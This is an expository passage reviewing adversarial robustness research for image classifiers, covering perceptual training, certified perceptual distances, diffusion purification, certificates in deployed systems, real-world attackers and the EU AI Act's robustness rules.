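In a test of how well LPIPS distance matches human vision, people saw an original and an attacked picture for one second each and judged whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance from AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference. Attacks that were about equally visible had very different distances under pixel norms, so a single pixel-norm ball covering all of them would have to be huge, whereas a moderate LPIPS ball can cover them.

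The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under four attacks that perceptual training did not use, and under the perceptual attack. "All four" is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every one of the four attacks.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warping | Recolouring | All four | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
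| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, own features | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet features | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Perceptual training with AlexNet features beat training on the four attacks themselves and took a quarter of the time, though it lost 12 points of clean accuracy. On 100 classes of ImageNet, with JPEG as a fifth attack, the best perceptually trained network withstood all five attacks on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for the best network trained on pixel changes.

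None of these results comes with a proof, and the training gives little protection against its own threat model. The perceptual attack left at most 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on the ImageNet classes (last column).

The attacks in the table are also less unfamiliar than they seem. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly every image vulnerable to ℓ2 changes or warping was vulnerable to the perceptual attack as well, which suggests that the perceptual ball already covers most of what those attacks do. Against the more visible attacks of ImageNet-UA, perceptual training has a much smaller lead. On the same hundred classes, Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 of 26.2% for it and 25.0% for their best ℓ2-trained network. (Elsewhere their paper gives the second figure as 22.6%.)

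### Fooling the distance

LPIPS depends on a neural network, so small changes to an image can cause errors in it, just as they can in a classifier. Earlier studies found this weakness in LPIPS, and *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo et al., 2023) demonstrated it in DreamSim, a newer perceptual distance that combines the features of three large networks.

One test of DreamSim used sets of three images, each with a reference and two variations. People had judged which variation looked more like the reference, and DreamSim agreed with them on 96.2% of sets. Agreement fell to 46.3% after an attack changed the reference by an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, and to 0.9% at a norm of 2.0. In another test, changes with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 moved ImageNet images an average DreamSim distance of about 0.6 from their originals, as far apart as some images of entirely different things.

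An attack of this kind finds two pictures that look identical to people but are far apart in perceptual distance. Some invisible changes therefore lie outside the ball used in perceptual training, and the classifier never trains on them. The opposite error would put pictures that people see as different inside the ball, and the classifier would learn to give them the same label. In practice the ball still contains many small pixel changes, since perceptual training raised accuracy under ℓ2 attacks to 33.3%, though training directly on ℓ2 changes gave 47.8%.

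### A certified distance

Ghazanfari and colleagues responded with LipSim, a perceptual distance that small pixel changes provably cannot move far. Its network f has Lipschitz constant 1, so its output never changes by more than the ℓ2 length of the change in the picture. The output is then scaled to length one, and the distance is

d(x, x′) = 1 − ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. If someone changes x by δ, the distance changes by

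|⟨f(x + δ) − f(x), f(x′)⟩| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖.

The first step holds because f(x′) has length 1, and the second because f has Lipschitz constant 1. Scaling could raise that constant above 1 if the output were shorter than 1 beforehand. LipSim abstains in such cases, but none occurred in the test data.

The same argument certifies which of two variations, x₀ or x₁, is closer to the reference x. Let M be the difference between the two distances. M changes by at most ‖δ‖·‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖, so the order cannot flip within a radius of

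R = M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖.

If the distances are 0.5 and 0.3 and the features of the two variations are 0.5 apart, the certified radius is (0.5 − 0.3)/0.5, or 0.4. The calculation needs no random sampling. Aounon Kumar and Tom Goldstein had earlier used randomized smoothing to certify perceptual distances, but Ghazanfari and colleagues consider the resulting bounds very loose.

LipSim is a constrained network that was trained to imitate DreamSim and then fine-tuned on human judgements. One version matched human judgements on 82.9% of sets. It was certifiably correct on 66.4% of sets at radius 0.14, 44.9% at 0.28 and 23.5% at 0.42. Another version still matched human judgements on 72.2% of sets under attacks of length 2.0.

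This proof covers judgements made with the distance under pixel changes within an ℓ2 ball, but not a classifier's predictions within a perceptual ball, which a defender against unforeseen attacks would want certified.

Extending LipSim to a classifier would not be hard. If two pictures are at LipSim distance d, their feature vectors, which have length one, are exactly √(2d) apart. If a classifier computed its scores as a linear function of these features, the top class's lead would give a LipSim distance within which the prediction is certified not to change, even for pictures with large pixel changes. However, the network itself determines which pictures count as close. As with perturbation sets learned from data, only experiments with people could show whether the certified ball contains the changes they consider harmless.

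### When robustness carries over

In 2022, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when robustness to the changes used in training extends to a larger set. They call the training set of changes the source, S, and the attacker's larger set the target, T. They split the classifier into a feature extractor h and a final classifier g, and define the *variation* of h over a threat model N as

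V(h, N) = average over x of [max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂],

where N(x) is the set of allowed versions of x. Variation measures how far an attacker can move the features. Their main theorem states that

L_T − L_S ≤ ρσ·V(h, T),

where L_T and L_S are the average losses under the worst change in each set, σ is the Lipschitz constant of g, and ρ that of the loss.

This holds because T contains S, so the most damaging version of a picture in T and the most damaging one in S both belong to T. Their features therefore differ by at most the largest difference between any two versions in T. The final classifier can magnify this difference by at most a factor of σ, and the loss by at most a further factor of ρ.

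The bound depends on variation over T, which the defender doesn't know. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that an *expansion function* s exists, such that the variation over T is at most s(V(h, S)) and s shrinks to zero as the source variation V(h, S) does. If such a function exists, reducing variation on familiar changes also limits the damage from unfamiliar ones. None exists for ordinary training, because its source set contains only the unaltered picture and the source variation is therefore zero for every network, however fragile. Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists between ℓp balls for linear feature extractors that do not stretch some directions far more than others. They leave open whether one exists for neural networks.

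They also measured variation in 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Doubling the ℓ∞ radius from 8/255 to 16/255 increased variation by a factor of at most 1.72. Expanding an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 to include ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 increased it by a factor of up to 16. Robustness thus seems to extend more easily to a somewhat larger ball of the same kind than to a different kind of change. These factors describe the tested networks and are not proven limits for others.

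The theorem guarantees a bound on average loss, but it gives a defender no usable number. Computing V(h, T) requires knowing T and finding the most different pair of pictures in it, which is at least as hard as finding the best attack. The bound is also loose, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that h outputs the class scores and has a variation of 5, which is within the range they measured. With the usual cross-entropy loss, ρ is √2, so the bound allows the loss to rise by about 7, whereas assigning equal probability to ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3.

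The theory works better as a guide to training. Dai and colleagues add a penalty to adversarial training for the largest feature difference they can find within the source set:

λ·max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂.

For a ResNet-18 trained on ℓ2 changes, this penalty raised accuracy under a combination of the source attack and warping from 0.8% to 34.4%, but lowered clean accuracy by three percentage points. For one trained on ℓ∞ changes, it raised accuracy under all the test attacks together from 2.5% to 12.6%, but lowered clean accuracy from 82.8% to 72.9%.

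They also combined the penalty with perceptual training. At the larger of two training radii, accuracy under the perceptual attack rose from 9.8% to 30.8%, but accuracy under the four other attacks together rose by only one point, to 28.8%. On ImageNet-UA, restricted to a hundred classes, Kaufmann and colleagues found that the combination raised UA2 from 26.2% to 29.5%, the best result in that comparison. Clean accuracy was 69.4%, down from 75.0% with perceptual training alone.

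### Cleaning the picture with a diffusion model

Purification with a diffusion model does not require training on attacks, because the model learns only from clean images. Like the method of Yoon and colleagues, it adds noise to the incoming image, then removes the noise before an ordinary classifier labels the result. There must be enough noise to remove the attack, but not so much that the object is lost too.

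DiffPure, the best-known method of this kind, originally reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Its robustness is difficult to measure because an attacker with full access needs the gradient of the loss through the entire purification process, and storing dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory. DiffPure's original evaluation used a numerical method that saves memory but can give inaccurate gradients. Other evaluations computed the gradient using a crude approximation of the purifier.

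In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead approximated the process with fewer denoising steps, so they could compute gradients through it directly. They used these gradients in PGD and averaged them over 20 random runs, because the same picture comes out slightly different each time. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255.

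| Defence | Earlier type of attack | Lee and Kim's attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP (diffusion) | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP (score-based, similar to diffusion) | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO (not diffusion) | 47.2% | 0.0% |

AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD here, even with the better gradients, and left DiffPure with a robust accuracy of 63.6%. Testing with a standard set of attacks can therefore overestimate the robustness of a defence that relies on randomness.

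Later work supports the lower figures. *ADBM* (2024) describes an attack that uses the full gradient by recomputing intermediate steps instead of storing them, and reports that DiffPure has 45.8% robust accuracy and 90.5% clean accuracy. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also treats the original 70.64% as an overestimate. The lower figure puts DiffPure roughly level with the ℓ∞-trained network of Laidlaw and colleagues, which had 49.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius. Purification still has some value, but it no longer looks better than adversarial training, and a stronger attack could lower its robust accuracy further.

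DiffPure uses the same components as the certified pipeline of Carlini and colleagues, but its reported accuracy is not certified. Randomized smoothing could provide a certificate, but the radius would be too small to cover these attacks. Under Lee and Kim's noise schedule, a hundred steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.17 on the scale from 0 to 1. Even if 100,000 votes were unanimous, the certified ℓ2 radius would be only about 0.65. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, nearly three times that radius.

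## What the guarantees are worth in a deployed system

Benchmarks test a classifier on its own. In a deployed system, it receives images from a camera or a website, and another program acts on the label it returns. The value of a guarantee depends on where in this chain something goes wrong.

### From the road to the decision

Fog, rain and dirt on the lens change a car camera's picture of a speed-limit sign far more than an ℓ2 certificate allows. The carmaker can measure average accuracy in fog, or put a statistical limit on the failure rate for an assumed distribution of fog. Certificates for rotation or brightness may cover a tilted camera or a darker sky, but only where the change follows the formula the certificate assumes.

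Someone may also have put a sticker on the sign. If it covers 10 by 10 pixels and shifts each pixel's three colour values by half the brightness scale, the change has an ℓ2 length of √(300 × 0.5²), or about 8.7. Smoothed classifiers certify only a minority of ImageNet pictures even at the much smaller radius of 3.0. Mangal and colleagues list physical attacks that have worked in experiments, such as eyeglasses that fool face recognition and patches that make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

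An ℓ2 certificate applies most directly when an attacker can edit an image file. In a car, an attacker with that much access could replace the whole image. The certificate is more useful on a website that filters uploads, where someone posting a forbidden image needs it to stay recognisable.

The label then goes to a program that controls the car's speed. This program may also use a map, earlier frames or another sensor, so a wrong label need not cause an accident. Mangal and colleagues describe the effect of a model's robustness on the safety of the larger system as relatively unexplored. They cite two encouraging findings about camera-based systems. More accurate vision models can allow stronger safety proofs for the whole system, and models trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on the inputs where they are robust.

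### What a test-set score guarantees

Developers can certify a classifier on a test set before release, or the deployed system can issue a certificate with every prediction. Mangal and colleagues proved a theorem about each case.

For the test set, let D be the distribution of ordinary pictures, and let D′ be any distribution that an attacker can produce by changing each picture from D by at most ε. Then

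certified accuracy on D at radius ε ≤ accuracy on D′.

If the classifier labels a picture correctly and certifies it at radius ε, an attack within that radius cannot change the predicted label. The theorem assumes that the attack does not change the true label either, so the prediction is still correct. Accuracy under such attacks is therefore at least the share of pictures that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at radius ε.

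The theorem assumes that ordinary pictures with different true labels are at least 2ε apart, and that no change of up to ε alters a picture's true label. Both assumptions are reasonable for most photographs at ε = 0.5.

A test set only estimates certified accuracy on D, the distribution its images come from. Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet images at radius 0.5. By Hoeffding's inequality, certified accuracy at that radius over the whole distribution is at least 66% with 99% confidence.

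The theorem's other conditions are more likely to fail in deployment. Apart from the attacker's changes, the system must receive images from the same distribution as the test set. A score measured on clear photographs therefore gives no bound for foggy ones, even if nobody attacks them.

The theorem also assumes that attackers have to work with the pictures they are given, and it averages over those pictures. On an upload site, attackers can choose their own pictures and keep trying until the classifier gets one wrong, so certified accuracy gives no bound on their success rate.

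### What a live certificate adds

In the second case, the system computes a certificate for the picture it receives. It returns the label if the certified radius is at least ε and abstains otherwise. When it returns a label, and an attacker has changed the original picture by at most ε, the original is within ε of the received picture and so inside the certified ball. The classifier would therefore have given the original the same label. This guarantee doesn't require the system to have access to the original.

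A certified label may still be wrong. If the classifier mistakes a clean picture of a 3 for an 8, the attacked version can receive a valid certificate for 8. If the attacker makes a change larger than ε, the certificate also no longer guarantees that the original and attacked images get the same label, because the original may lie outside the certified ball.

An attacker can also try to make the check fail. Moving a picture by 0.5 can reduce its certified radius by up to 0.5, so the picture needs a radius of 1.0 to guarantee that 0.5 remains after any such attack. Carlini and colleagues certified only 54.3% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 1.0. On the remaining pictures, an attacker may be able to force an abstention. Mangal and colleagues note that attackers can exploit failed checks to make a model less useful.

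### Two minutes for one certificate

The pipeline of Carlini and colleagues processes 825 CIFAR-10 images a second on an A100 data-centre processor, so a certificate based on 100,000 votes takes 121 seconds. Certifying every frame from a 30-frame-per-second camera would require more than 3,600 of these processors.

ImageNet pictures take much longer. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image with a batch size of 32. At that speed, 10,000 votes take more than four hours if the 1.5 seconds covers one noisy copy, or about eight minutes if it covers the whole batch.

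Mangal and colleagues consider smoothing too computationally intensive for live use and recommend Lipschitz networks, which need only one run per input. But certifying a live prediction by smoothing often takes far fewer than 100,000 noisy samples. The table shows the computation required and the certified radius at σ = 0.5, with the usual failure probability of one in a thousand.

| Votes | Time at 825 a second | Radius if all votes agree | Radius if 99% agree |
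|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 seconds | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 seconds | 1.23 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 12 seconds | 1.60 | 1.11 |
| 100,000 | 121 seconds | 1.91 | 1.15 |

If 99% of the votes agree, a thousand times as much computation less than doubles the radius. A radius of 0.5 requires only 40 unanimous votes, plus a small separate batch to choose the candidate label. For small images, this can be done in well under a second.

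A deployed system may need a lower failure probability. At 30 certificates a second, a failure probability of one in a thousand could mean about a hundred invalid certificates an hour. Lowering it to one in a billion raises the number of unanimous votes needed to certify a radius of 0.5 from 40 to 120, which is still practical.

A system that needs only a label can use even fewer votes, such as the ten that Carlini and colleagues give as an example. However, the theorem about test-set accuracy then applies only to the ideal classifier, which votes over all possible noisy copies. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, an attack of length 1.0 could reduce the share of "dog" votes from 99% to 63%. The ideal classifier would still output "dog", but "dog" would win a majority of ten votes only about 71% of the time.

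The usual prediction procedure avoids most such errors by abstaining unless the winning class's lead is statistically significant. With only ten votes, it always abstains at the 0.1% significance level, because two equally likely classes would produce a unanimous vote about 0.2% of the time.

### When the classifier abstains

Abstentions can be frequent. In Jeong and Shin's test under strong noise, the diffusion pipeline abstained on 43.8% of pictures. A website can send such pictures to a person, but a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than 30 metres in the time 1,000 votes take. It needs to fall back on another sensor, a map or a safe default such as slowing down.

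The system can also let an ordinary classifier answer whenever the smoothed one abstains, as Jeong and Shin did when they measured empirical accuracy. An attacker can then bypass the certificate by changing the picture so that the smoothed classifier's vote is too close and it abstains. The picture then goes to the ordinary classifier, which small pixel changes can usually fool, and the same change may both force the abstention and fool the ordinary classifier. The system should at least flag uncertified answers for the program that acts on the label.

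### How real attackers evade classifiers

Certificates protect against an attacker who searches for the most damaging small change. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for such attackers in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers had known for decades.

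This sample is biased because a successful adversarial example would make the detector confident in a wrong answer and so would never reach the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

One explanation for attackers' simple tactics is that they choose the cheapest method that works, and human skill can be cheaper than computation. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing and needed 320 and 608 queries to the detector, respectively.

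Attackers often face more than one model. Facebook's spam filter has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer has to get past all of them. The early layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, such as those that send many queries.

Other evidence also suggests that ordinary security failures matter more. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) collected 32 AI security incidents and found that many resulted from neglect of established security and privacy practices. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concludes that attacks on machine learning occur but are less common than other security incidents.

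*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes an exception in which attackers trained a substitute for a detector made by the security company Proofpoint, then used it to design adversarial examples that evaded the original. The method can therefore work against a commercial product, though one case is little evidence of how common it is.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), citing earlier work by Apruzzese, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detection systems. Incident reports are also scarce, and Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that nobody had proposed a scheme for collecting AI security incidents, although collecting AI safety incidents will become a legal requirement.

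Most of this evidence concerns phishing, spam and computer networks and may not apply to cameras, but it helps explain why companies have shown little interest in certificates. Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that practitioners were willing to deploy models vulnerable to adversarial examples and that certified defences were not widely adopted.

### A false sense of security

Even a correct proof can create the false sense of security that Jeong and Shin warned of. A buyer who hears that a classifier is "certifiably robust" may assume that the guarantee covers fog or stickers, or that a certified label is correct. A company may report certified accuracy from a test set, then deploy a system that issues no certificates and bases each prediction on ten votes.

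Judging by the incidents Grosse and colleagues collected, a company that spends its security budget on certificates and neglects access control may leave open the route that attackers actually use.

A developer can prevent much of this confusion by describing what the certificate covers in visible terms, such as brightness levels, as well as giving a radius. Users also need to know how often the system abstains and what it does when it abstains.

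### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act regulates robustness in systems it classes as high-risk, such as medical devices and some systems used in policing or hiring. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its environment, and must resist people who try to alter their behaviour. Their makers must also take measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate".

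In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) match the duty to withstand errors and faults with research on robustness to noise and data shifts, which include corruptions. They match the duty to resist manipulation with research on adversarial robustness.

Article 15 sets no radius or benchmark and does not require a proof. Nolte and colleagues stress that it applies to whole systems, whereas most research concerns single models. A backup sensor could therefore help a maker comply without changing the classifier. Makers must also declare their system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Nolte and colleagues find that the article leaves accuracy's role in measuring robustness unclear, so makers may or may not have to declare accuracy in fog or under attack.

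Technical standards are supposed to supply the details, and makers who follow an officially approved standard can presume they comply. The Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but they are late. One draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, covers cybersecurity, including adversarial examples. It reached the enquiry stage in May 2026 and is listed for publication in January 2027.

Partly because of such delays, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Under the amending law published by the Council of the EU (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

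Article 15's requirements apply to cars and aircraft only indirectly, through the laws for each sector. Since the same amendment, this is also true of machinery. In aviation, for instance, the Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act. In a 2026 paper, EASA expects evidence, including robustness testing and performance monitoring, that a system works safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain", the conditions its maker intends it for.

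This approach suits certificates for named transformations better than certificates for pixel changes. The maker of a runway detector could declare a range of camera angles and prove that the detector's output is stable across that range. The maker would still have to test robustness to rain on the lens.
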